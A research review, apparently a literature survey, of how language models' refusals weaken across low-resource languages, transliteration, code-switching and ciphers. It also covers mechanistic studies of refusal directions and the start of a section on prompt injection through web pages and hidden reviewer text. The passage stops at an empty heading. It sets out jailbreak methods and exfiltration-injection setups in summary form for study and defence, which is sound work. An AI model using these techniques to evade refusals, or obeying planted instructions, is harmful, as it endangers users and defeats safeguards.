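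Under plain translation, Llama's average attack success rate rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% in the lower two. The rate was 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. In Swahili, Qwen's rate was 96% and Aya's was 95%, although Aya averaged only about 35% in the bottom tier.

These rates count every reply that the WildGuard classifier did not label a refusal. Ifebi and colleagues first removed replies that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, but a fluent reply that misses the point would still count. Under a similar rule, GPT-4's 2023 result in Guarani would rise from 16% to 82%, because most of its replies were unclear. Llama's 100% in Yoruba therefore means that it almost never refused, but it may have given usable help far less often.

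If a model answers the harmless twins sensibly in Yoruba, it probably understands the harmful requests too. Ifebi and colleagues use the twins mainly to study the models' internal activations, though. The activations suggest that a model often detects that a request is harmful but doesn't refuse it.

#### Transliteration

Rewriting translated prompts in Latin letters made attacks succeed far more often in some languages that models otherwise handled well. The attack success rate rose from 15% to 99% for Llama in Hindi and from 14% to 98% for Aya in Korean. For Llama in Chinese, it reached 97%. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to transliteration depends more on a language's script than on the amount of training data in that language.

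The Hindi result is easier to believe, because people often type Hindi in Latin letters and a model will have seen plenty of it. The romanized Chinese result is more doubtful, because the benchmark leaves out tone marks, so each syllable could stand for many characters, and because a confused reply would still count as a success.

The results for languages that already use Latin letters are strange. Qwen's compliance rate in Yoruba fell from 75% under plain translation to 0% under transliteration, but romanizing Yoruba should change little beyond the accents. The paper also puts that result 38 points below English, which implies that Qwen complied with 38% of the English prompts in this condition, even though transliteration should leave English unchanged. An error in preparing or scoring these prompts may explain both results. The apparent safety of transliterated Yoruba is therefore hard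 to trust, but the rise for Hindi and Korean is consistent enough across models to take seriously.

#### Code-switching

To test code-switching, Ifebi and colleagues translated only the words that distinguish a harmful prompt from its harmless counterpart and left the rest in English. Success rates varied less between tiers than under plain translation. In Zulu, they were 85% for Llama and 62% for Aya. In Guarani, they were 46% for Llama and 42% for Aya.

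This may not be a cleaner test, because the model can read most of the sentence but may be unable to read the harmful part. If it can't tell what a letter about some group is supposed to say, the request looks harmless to it, and writing a friendly letter isn't a refusal. The figures are also lower in Guarani than in Zulu, which doesn't fit the idea that less training data always means less safety.

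Prompts that mixed languages also got past older commercial models, succeeding 67% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 40% of the time against GPT-4 in a test cited by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review of 50 studies. They point out that code-switching is ordinary in much of Africa. A safety filter that treats mixed languages as suspicious would block many people who mean no harm.

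Sending a prompt through an extra round of machine translation also raised success rates, from 14% to 51% for Aya in Korean and from 15% to 48% for Llama in Hindi. The final prompt is in the same language and script as the plain translation and differs only in wording. It's unclear whether refusal in these models depends that much on wording or whether the extra translation made some requests less harmful.

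### Newer commercial models

The best evidence on commercial models comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026). They ran the MultiJail prompts in ten languages on 61 configurations, each a model from one of five companies with particular settings for how random its replies are. They sampled ten replies to each prompt, about 1.9 million in all, and had GPT-5.2 judge them.

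| Family | Unsafe replies, all languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | All 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | None |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | None |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | All 16 |

The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from the 2023 studies. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. With reasoning turned off, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

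Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok offered less in Bengali because it understood less. They had another model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's replies, and it found them in 2.2%. After correcting for these, English was still 6 to 9 points worse than every low-resource language. In the examples they read by hand, Grok complied in detail in English and refused briefly in the other language. Grok's high rate in English suggests that the reversal comes more from weak refusal in English than from unusually strong refusal elsewhere.

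The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second test set, XSafety, but not in exactly the same ones. Eight of them were GPT configurations, and eight fewer were Grok. The reversal therefore isn't specific to MultiJail, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

The table doesn't show much improvement over GPT-4 in 2023, which averaged about 5.5% across the same ten languages. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Zhang and colleagues used a different judge and allowed more randomness in the replies. They tested several small, fast models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the companies have since released newer ones. These results don't establish that current flagship models have a small gap, though it would be reasonable to expect one.

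In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) also found that translation alone had little effect. They tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to 17.4% of the prompts in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili, and no other model exceeded 10% in any language. Every model's rate was still lowest in English. These figures come from only 47 prompts, because they kept only those with the best machine translations.

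They contrast their results with the 83% rate that Deng and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili. But that figure must come from the test that added a jailbreak. Without the jailbreak, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 14.9% over three low-resource languages, including Swahili. Bengali was at 28.3%, so Swahili can't have been above 16.5%. The fall in Zulu, from 53% for GPT-4 in 2023 to at most 17.4%, is better evidence of progress, although the prompts and models differ.

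Marx and Dunaiski had much more success with conversations that spread a harmful aim over several messages. In English, these conversations worked between 53% and 84% of the time, depending on the model. Machine translation into a low-resource language usually made them less effective. The average success rate was 73% in English and 49% in isiZulu, where the models more often gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies.

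When native speakers corrected the translations and carried on the conversations themselves, the rate rose by about 12 points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. However, human testers also raised the rate by 15 points in English, where no translation was needed, so much of the increase probably came from people adapting to the model's previous reply.

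Lemofouet and colleagues describe a persistent multilingual safety gap, a more pessimistic conclusion than these two studies suggest. But the main attack figures they cite are the 79% for GPT-4, the threefold difference in MultiJail and the code-switching rates above, all for models that OpenAI has replaced. The gap does persist in the small open models that Ifebi and colleagues tested, which matters because anyone can download such a model and build a local-language service on it.

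### Combining a language with a cipher

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in Safety Risks Across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries*, combined translation with ciphers. They tested GPT-4 in April 2024, so the results are historical. They used 1,000 prompts about self-harm, violence and drugs in English, Spanish and Hindi written in Latin letters. One cipher replaced each letter with an emoji, and the other scrambled the letters within each word. Each request came with 15 worked examples, and people coded the replies.

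| Cipher and language | Complied (%) | Refused (%) | Other (%) | Complied, as a share of clear replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, English | 70 | 25 | 5 | 74 |
| Emoji, Spanish | 66 | 20 | 14 | 77 |
| Emoji, Hindi | 79 | 18 | 3 | 81 |
| Scrambled, English | 63 | 34 | 2 | 65 |
| Scrambled, Spanish | 54 | 27 | 19 | 67 |
| Scrambled, Hindi | 87 | 5 | 8 | 95 |

Without a cipher, the success rate was below 5% in all three languages. GPT-4 in 2024 refused nearly all the plain requests in romanized Hindi, whereas Llama's 8-billion-parameter model almost never refused them in Minionese. The languages differed only once the cipher had weakened refusal. A developer who tested languages and ciphers separately would have missed how badly GPT-4 did on scrambled Hindi.

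Joshi and colleagues call Spanish the least vulnerable of the three languages. The last column, calculated from their counts, doesn't support this. GPT-4 refused fewer requests in Spanish than in English, and the attack success rate was lower in Spanish only because more of the replies were ambiguous.

The study didn't test Hindi in its own script, so we can't tell whether the problem was the language or the Latin letters. The worked examples may also have contributed, as they did in CipherChat. Because scrambling has no fixed key, unscrambling a reply takes guesswork. Joshi and colleagues had GPT-4 unscramble its own replies, so some of the text they categorized may contain its guesses.

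### Translated harms and local ones

Most multilingual tests begin with English prompts, so they measure how models handle the concerns of English speakers. *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* compares prompts translated directly into Japanese, Thai, Korean and Khmer with versions rewritten to fit local customs and laws. The adapted prompts had a higher attack success rate in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 points on average. The four models were small and open, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial ones.

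*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then rewrote them as people in their communities would phrase them. The researchers mainly studied the activations of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but also calculated how likely each model was to produce a standard refusal. The average probability was 1.05% for the literal versions and 1.15% for the adapted ones.

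Adaptation made almost no difference in the African languages. This need not contradict the Asian result, because better phrasing can't reduce refusals much when a model already refuses almost no literal translations. The 1% figure is also rough, because it counts only stock phrases, and these models often repeated themselves, copied the prompt or switched languages. In one case Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent Swahili, which is clearer evidence of a failure to refuse.

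Benchmarks translated from English can miss local harms. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, told users in Hausa that toxic local products were safe. A translated benchmark would be unlikely to include those products. Even well-translated prompts can also fit the target culture poorly. Native speakers examined 30 such prompts from MultiJail that had unusually large differences from English and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, including references to the FBI and American social security numbers.

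### Errors in the prompts and the scoring

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the model, the language and the individual prompt. They borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. The probability of a safe reply is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. The parameter β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result to a probability. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

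Badly translated prompts had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations. If α is 1, θ − β is 3, and δ and γ are zero, the chance of a safe reply is 95.3% in English, 94.7% with a typical good translation and 91.8% with a typical bad one. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Deng and colleagues had also found little difference on average, with GPT-3.5 Turbo giving unsafe replies to 10.2% of the human translations and 11.2% of the machine ones.

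A few errors were serious, however. In MultiJail, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car" in one language, so a model that answered would be doing nothing wrong, and a request about drugging a drink had become one about stealing it. Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found problems in 11%, although Deng and colleagues had aimed for a pass rate of over 97%. Some of the English originals are also questionable. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Refusing to answer that question is over-refusal, but it counts as safe behavior.

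These errors matter more now than they did in 2023. They could hardly have produced the difference between 1% in English and 53% in Zulu, but when a model's unsafe rate is 3% in one language and 4% in another, a few bad prompts out of 315 could account for the gap.

Model judges are another source of error. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2's agreement with human raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.96 in English and a still good 0.80 to 0.83 over all ten languages. But native speakers checked only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali replies. For the other languages, including Swahili and Javanese, the raters relied on Google Translate. Translation errors could therefore mislead the raters in the languages where the judge is most likely to need checking. Oppong and colleagues report no attack success rates because they consider model judges too unreliable in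 the four African languages they studied.

Yong et al., Deng et al. and Ifebi et al. all translated replies back into English before scoring them. Deng et al. argue that this is good enough because one can usually tell a refusal from an answer even in a poor translation. That is probably true, but judging whether instructions would work is much harder from a poor translation. Ifebi et al. acknowledge that back-translation gets worse in their lowest tier and could bias the success rates there.

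Tests in low-resource languages also need several replies per prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that models were more likely in these languages than in English to refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another. A study that takes one reply per prompt can badly misjudge how often a model refuses a given prompt, even if the study's average refusal rate is about right.

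## Why does refusal fail to carry over?

In small open models, a harmful request in a low-resource language usually still produces different internal activity from a harmless one, but this difference often doesn't trigger refusal. In the languages these models handle worst, the difference may be absent. Researchers have made hardly any comparable measurements on ciphers.

### Two explanations from 2023

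According to the mismatched generalization account, refusal fails to carry over because safety training covers fewer forms of text than pretraining does, and nothing guarantees that refusal will extend to the rest. This doesn't explain why instruction following, which developers also teach after pretraining, does carry over to Base64. Wei and colleagues observe that instruction following generalizes better than refusal, but they don't explain why.

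Their other hypothesis is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one test, Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. That instruction is harmless, but in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening. GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was "Hello!". It answered 25% when the prompt forbade the usual wording of a refusal, and 0% when those rules were reversed. All these requests were in plain English, so unfamiliar input can't explain the failures. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which models refuse less when they must answer a multiple-choice question with a letter.

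A researcher can tell the two explanations apart by changing only the form of a request. If refusal then fails, no new instruction was competing with it. Many attacks change more than the form. The Base64 attack worked much better when the reply also had to be in Base64, which changes how the reply begins. CipherChat added examples of an assistant complying.

Extra training is an imperfect test of whether refusal fails because the input's form is unfamiliar or because the model's objectives conflict. Adding examples of refusal in an unfamiliar form should reduce the first problem but leave the second. But Wei and colleagues think role-play jailbreaks exploit competing objectives, and Claude v1.3 still refused every one they tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it to. The model also refused a harmless request in the same role-play, so its resistance came with over-refusal.

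Examining the model's internals is a more promising way to distinguish the two explanations. If objectives compete, the model should represent the request as harmful and comply anyway. If safety training hasn't generalized to an encoding, cipher or language, the model may not represent the request as harmful, or that representation may not trigger refusal as it usually would. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their evidence as indirect.

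### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, with thousands of entries in most current models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the space of these activations largely controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

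To find such a direction, researchers take some prompts that the model refuses and some that it answers. They record the activations at one layer near the end of each prompt, average them within each group, and subtract:

r = (mean activations of refused prompts) − (mean activations of answered prompts)

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

s(x) = r̂ · h(x)

Dividing by the length ‖r‖ keeps only the direction. For a new prompt x with activations h(x), the score s(x) measures how far h(x) lies along that direction. In the simplest account, the model refuses when s(x) is above a threshold τ.

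Suppose activations had only two entries, with refused prompts averaging (6, 5) and answered prompts averaging (3, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful English request at (6, 4.5) scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 7.2. If the threshold is 5, the model refuses it. The table compares this request with its equivalents in three other languages. All the numbers are invented.

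| Language | Harmful request | Score | Harmless request | Score | Harmful request refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (6, 4.5) | 7.2 | (3, 1.5) | 3.0 | Yes |
| A | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (3, 1) | 2.6 | No |
| B | (5, 2) | 4.6 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | No |
| C | (5, 0) | 3.0 | (1, 3) | 3.0 | No |

In language A, the two requests have identical activations, so the model doesn't represent the harm at all. In language B, it represents the harm, but too weakly to trigger refusal. Lowering the threshold to 4 for that language would fix this. In language C, the activations are far apart, but the difference between them is at a right angle to the refusal direction. A separate classifier could distinguish the requests, but changing the threshold wouldn't help.

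Arditi and colleagues also tested whether the direction causes refusal or only accompanies it. When they removed the direction from the activations at every layer, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it at one layer, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

They computed their direction from harmful and harmless prompts, whereas Ifebi and colleagues computed theirs from English prompts that the model had refused or answered. The two methods should give similar results in English, where models refuse most harmful prompts, but the results could differ a lot in a language where models rarely refuse.

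Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds were more like one another than like refusals of tasks the model couldn't do. But steering a model along any of these directions had a similar effect, raising both refusal and over-refusal.

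### Recognizing harm without refusing

Researchers can also measure recognition of harm separately from refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, build on earlier work that found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction at the formatting tokens that follow it. They measured both in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B under three kinds of successful jailbreak:

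| Jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Hiding the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Competing objectives would predict the role-play result. The code result fits the version of mismatched generalization in which the model doesn't register the harm. The reworded requests are harder to explain, because the models complied even though the requests activated the refusal direction. That shouldn't happen if the score on that direction determines whether a model refuses.

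Chua and colleagues then measured the harm signal in the first 32 tokens of each reply. It returned strongly for role-play and rewording, and moderately for code. The models apparently detected the harmful content only after they had started producing it, too late to switch to a refusal.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) offers some evidence that jailbreaks relying on competing objectives and those relying on mismatched generalization may share a mechanism. The researchers calculated how each type of jailbreak changed the activations of four older open models, then subtracted that change while the models processed other jailbreaks. This usually restored refusal, even when the two jailbreaks came from different categories. Effective jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most of the models, but a larger drop didn't clearly make a jailbreak more effective.

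### What happens in low-resource languages?

Ifebi and colleagues looked for a harm signal in the 18 languages of Minionese. For each language and layer, they trained a probe to separate harmful prompts from their harmless twins. They report the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In the upper three tiers, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. The third tier includes Hindi and Swahili, so the harm was detectable even in some languages where the models often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu, both in the bottom tier, the AUC fell toward 0.5 in the late layers.

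The angle between the activation patterns that distinguish harm in English and those that do so in each other language was 40 to 65 degrees in the top tier and about 85 to 90 degrees in the bottom one. When the angle is close to 90 degrees, harmful requests may barely activate a refusal direction learned from English, as in language C.

Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the main failure is a usable harm signal that doesn't reach the refusal threshold, but they classified most failures as mixed, meaning that the harm and refusal signals were both weak. They also used a threshold of 0.95 for all three models, although the gap between harmful and harmless English prompts along the main refusal direction ranged from 2.8 in Llama to 9.7 in Qwen, so the cut-off may not be equivalent across models. The probe results cover only plain translation, so their separate explanations for transliteration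 and code-switching have less support.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and tried it on the others. This is a stricter test than training a new probe for each language, because a new probe may find differences that play no part in refusal. The models did use this direction, because removing it at the best layer cut refusal of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two.

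The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them. But harmful prompts scored lower than in high-resource languages, as they did in language B. Adding the direction restored many refusals, though low-resource languages required a larger amount.

The two studies' results differ for Yoruba, where Ifebi and colleagues found the harm signal close to chance in late layers. Aziz and colleagues measured earlier layers, which may explain part of the difference. Their harmful and harmless prompts were also easier to tell apart, because they differed in topic and style as well as harmfulness. The harmful ones came from collections such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The twins in Minionese are more closely matched.

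#### The repair

If the signal is present but too weak, it should be possible to strengthen it without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues built a gate that uses a prompt's activations to classify it as harmful or harmless. The gate adds the direction from the high-resource languages for harmful prompts and removes it for harmless ones. They trained one version on high-resource languages alone and another with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language added. The table shows selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged over six low-resource languages.

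| Model | Unmodified | Gate, high-resource data only | Gate, with 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the target-language examples, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. The better of two existing steering methods, given the same data, reached a selectivity of 33.6, no better than the unmodified models. The gate didn't reduce scores on a multilingual version of MMLU, and it slowed the models by about 2% or less.

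A few examples helped a lot, which is good evidence that the models already had a usable harm signal. But the repaired models still failed to refuse a third of the harmful prompts. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were prompts that the gate had wrongly classified as harmless. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the gate had correctly flagged but the model answered even with the direction added. Qwen's refusal rate in Amharic rose from 4.4% to only 32.2%. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Its more careful claim, that a complete absence of harm information can't explain many of the failures, is well supported for these three models.

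### Do all languages share a refusal direction?

The repair depends on a refusal direction from some languages also working in others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found that it can, in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated English prompts into 13 languages to make PolyRefuse, the dataset that Aziz and colleagues later extended. Removing the English direction made models comply with far more harmful requests in every language where they normally refused. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect. In Yoruba, removing the English direction raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance rate from 57% to 87%, while adding it instead lowered the rate to 28%.

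One proposed explanation for the remaining failures is that models separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English, but the silhouette scores used to measure this separation can't explain which languages fail. The score is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, but it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

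Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested Qwen 2.5 14B. This table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, first normally and then after Ivanova removed a direction computed from English, Bashkir or Tajik:

| Language of request | Normal | English direction removed | Bashkir direction removed | Tajik direction removed |
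|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 43.9 | 71.9 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 72.2 | 88.6 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 84.6 | 92.0 |

Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already so high that it had little room to rise. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the increase by the largest increase possible:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

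By this measure, removing the English direction achieved 81% of the possible increase in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English and made the model comply less often in Bashkir itself. Removing the Tajik direction achieved about 30% of the possible increase in English and 63% in Belarusian. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably affects refusal in any of the languages, but these results show that this is too strong for Tajik.

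The two papers are mostly compatible, because they took directions from different kinds of language. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on languages in which the models refuse consistently. In Bashkir and Tajik, Qwen rarely refuses and hardly separates harmful from harmless prompts, so the difference between their averages is probably mostly noise. Adding the English direction still cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. It seems that languages share a mechanism for refusal, but that requests in some of them rarely activate it.

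Ivanova tested one model on machine-translated requests. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native knowledge of the three languages, and was least confident about Bashkir. Some of the apparent compliance could therefore come from requests that translation had made harmless.

### Meaning or trigger words?

The signal these studies call harm might partly be a response to alarming words, such as "steal" or "bomb". If models learn to refuse when such words appear, a cipher or translation could prevent refusal just by replacing them.

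Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, point out that standard test sets are full of such language. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite harmful requests without the alarming wording while keeping the intent, then tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On AdvBench, the rewriting raised the average attack success rate from 3.86% to 87.54%. On HarmBench, another common test set, the rate was 10.55% before the rewriting and 79.10% after it. The rewritten requests were in ordinary English, so unusual encodings and unfamiliar languages can't explain the increase.

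However, the rewriting often also moved the request into a fictional setting, such as a game world. Fiction is itself a familiar way to get around refusal, and it can make a request less harmful. GPT-5.1 also judged the replies and rated at least 98% of them, on average, as usable in the real world, which seems high for advice about imaginary situations. Measuring the effect of the wording alone would have required a version that changed the wording but kept the real-world setting.

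When models refuse, they must be responding to something more abstract than the spelling of trigger words. GPT-4 refused most harmful requests in Base64 when it could answer normally, although the alarming words weren't visible in the text. The English refusal direction also works in Chinese and Thai, which share almost no words with English. But models could still be responding to the meaning of individual words rather than the purpose of the whole request.

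The probe results don't settle whether models recognize harm or only alarming words. In Minionese, a letter "inciting violence" is paired with one "encouraging peace", so a probe could succeed by detecting violent vocabulary. A better test would include harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and harmful requests without them. If the harm signal followed the words in both cases, trigger words would explain much of what these studies found.

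### How much of this applies to ciphers?

Very little of the evidence from model internals concerns ciphers or encodings. Ball and colleagues took most of their jailbreaks from Wei and colleagues, but left out those that used Base64 or ROT13. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) included both, and found that probes trained on some types of attack generalized poorly to other types.

This may be hard to study because researchers need access to a model's activations, so they usually use small open models, which are often worse at reading ciphers. If a model can't read Base64, as Wei and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a missing harm signal isn't evidence of mismatched generalization, because the model doesn't understand the request.

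The closest substitute for a test on ciphers is the code jailbreak in *HARC*, which suppressed both the harm signal and the refusal signal. But models see a lot of computer code in training, so the result may not carry over.

Refusal might also fail on ciphers for a reason that doesn't apply to translation. Huang and colleagues suggest that decoding a difficult cipher uses up capacity that the model needs to judge whether a request is safe. If so, models should refuse less reliably as ciphers get harder, even when the ciphers are equally unfamiliar. Rivasseau observed that models refuse after first writing out the plain text. This fits both Huang's account and mismatched generalization, because writing out the text finishes the decoding and makes the request familiar.

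A direct test would need an open model that reads Base64 fluently. Researchers could compute its refusal direction in English, then compare how harmful and harmless Base64 requests score along that direction. If the harmful ones scored higher but stayed below the refusal threshold, a repair like the one by Aziz and colleagues might work for encodings too. If the scores were the same and no probe could separate the requests, the model would first have to learn to recognize the harm.

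## Does resistance to prompt injection weaken in the same way?

The limited evidence suggests that resistance to prompt injection mostly doesn't weaken in the same way. In tests without a separate filter, models usually follow a planted instruction less often when it is in Base64 or another language than when it is in plain English. Attackers use translation and misspelling with some success, but mainly to get past filters and other added defenses. However, few of the tests checked whether the model could read the altered instruction, so some of the apparent resistance may be a failure to understand it.

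### Why injection is a different problem

A planted instruction may be harmless in itself, and whether it is an attack can depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. The model should treat that instruction as part of the text if the user asked for a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user asked it to do what the document says. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) points out that even without an attacker, a model that follows instructions too readily may act on ones written for a human reader.

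Refusal requires a model to recognize harm in the text, whereas resistance to injection requires it to keep track of where the text came from. Encoding a sentence on a web page doesn't change its source. A model that ignored every instruction on web pages wouldn't need to understand those instructions, so in principle this behavior should generalize to new encodings and languages more easily than refusal does. But a model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of tokens. If it has learned to resist injection by detecting certain phrases rather than by tracking sources, an attacker could hide those phrases by encoding or translating them.

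Resistance is also harder to measure than refusal. When a model doesn't understand a harmful request, its reply usually shows it. When it doesn't understand a planted instruction, it simply carries on with the user's task, which is also what a model with good judgment would do. If a filter checks the text first, the attack success rate (here, the share of planted instructions that the model carries out) depends on three things:

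P(success) = P(passes the filter) × P(model understands it) × P(model follows it, if understood)

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Form | Passes the filter | Understood | Followed, if understood | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 40% | 100% | 10% | 4.0% |
| Encoded | 90% | 60% | 10% | 5.4% |

Encoding helps the attacker here even though it doesn't make the model more likely to follow the injected instructions. Without the filter, encoding would lower the attack's success rate from 10% to 6%.

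### The same instruction in different forms

#### Web pages

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*. They hid instructions in a web page that an AI agent had to summarize. The instructions told the agent to look up a secret in a company's files and send it to the attacker's server. They used 89 attack texts, each in its original form and in 11 variations, which included Base64, binary, Hindi, emoji and added zero-width characters. They tested each model once on each of the 1,068 attacks, with no other defense in place.

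The original versions succeeded most often, averaging more than 12% across the models. A variation that only added control codes at the front did almost as well. In general, the more a variation changed the text, the less often it worked.

Results varied far more between models than between versions of the attack. Grok 4 carried out 72.4% of all the attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano carried out none. The attacks included 89 in Hindi and 89 in Base64. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Hindi result is more informative because the model could certainly read the text. At least for this attack, its resistance didn't depend on the instruction being in English.

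Base64 attacks failed even against models with 8 billion parameters, and Rall and colleagues infer that defenses against Base64 have improved. It's at least as likely that the small models couldn't decode it. The attack also required the agent to reproduce a web address exactly, so one decoding error could make it fail. The researchers themselves conclude that no model could read the text encoded in binary.

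#### Papers under review

In June 2025, researchers found that some papers posted online contained hidden text asking AI reviewers for a favorable review. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test of one such text, in plain English, on GPT-4o. The model ignored the request to leave out negative points. It is unclear whether the request for a positive review worked, because GPT-4o rated the papers very highly anyway.

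In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) avoided this problem by asking for a rejection. They hid the same instruction, in white text and in one of four languages, in each of 484 papers accepted by a leading machine learning conference. They had Llama 3, an open model from 2024, review each version and compared the results with its review of the untouched paper.

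| Language of the instruction | Harsher decision | Moved from accept to strong reject | Average change in score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.2% | 52.5% | −6.16 |
| Japanese | 99.0% | 42.4% | −5.20 |
| Chinese | 88.0% | 22.1% | −4.20 |
| Arabic | 19.8% | 0.0% | −0.05 |

No translation worked better than English. The Arabic instruction had practically no effect. Decisions became stricter for 19.8% of the papers and more lenient for 17.2%. One would expect changes in both directions if the extra text merely disturbed the model's judgment a little, so even the 19.8% overstates the instruction's effect.

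Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 follows instructions less reliably in Arabic. The result would then reflect a failure to understand or follow the instruction rather than successful safety training. The instruction may also have been garbled when they extracted the text from PDFs, which can scramble Arabic because it runs from right to left. They report no check that it arrived intact. Asking the model to translate the hidden line would have been a simple control.

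#### Invisible text

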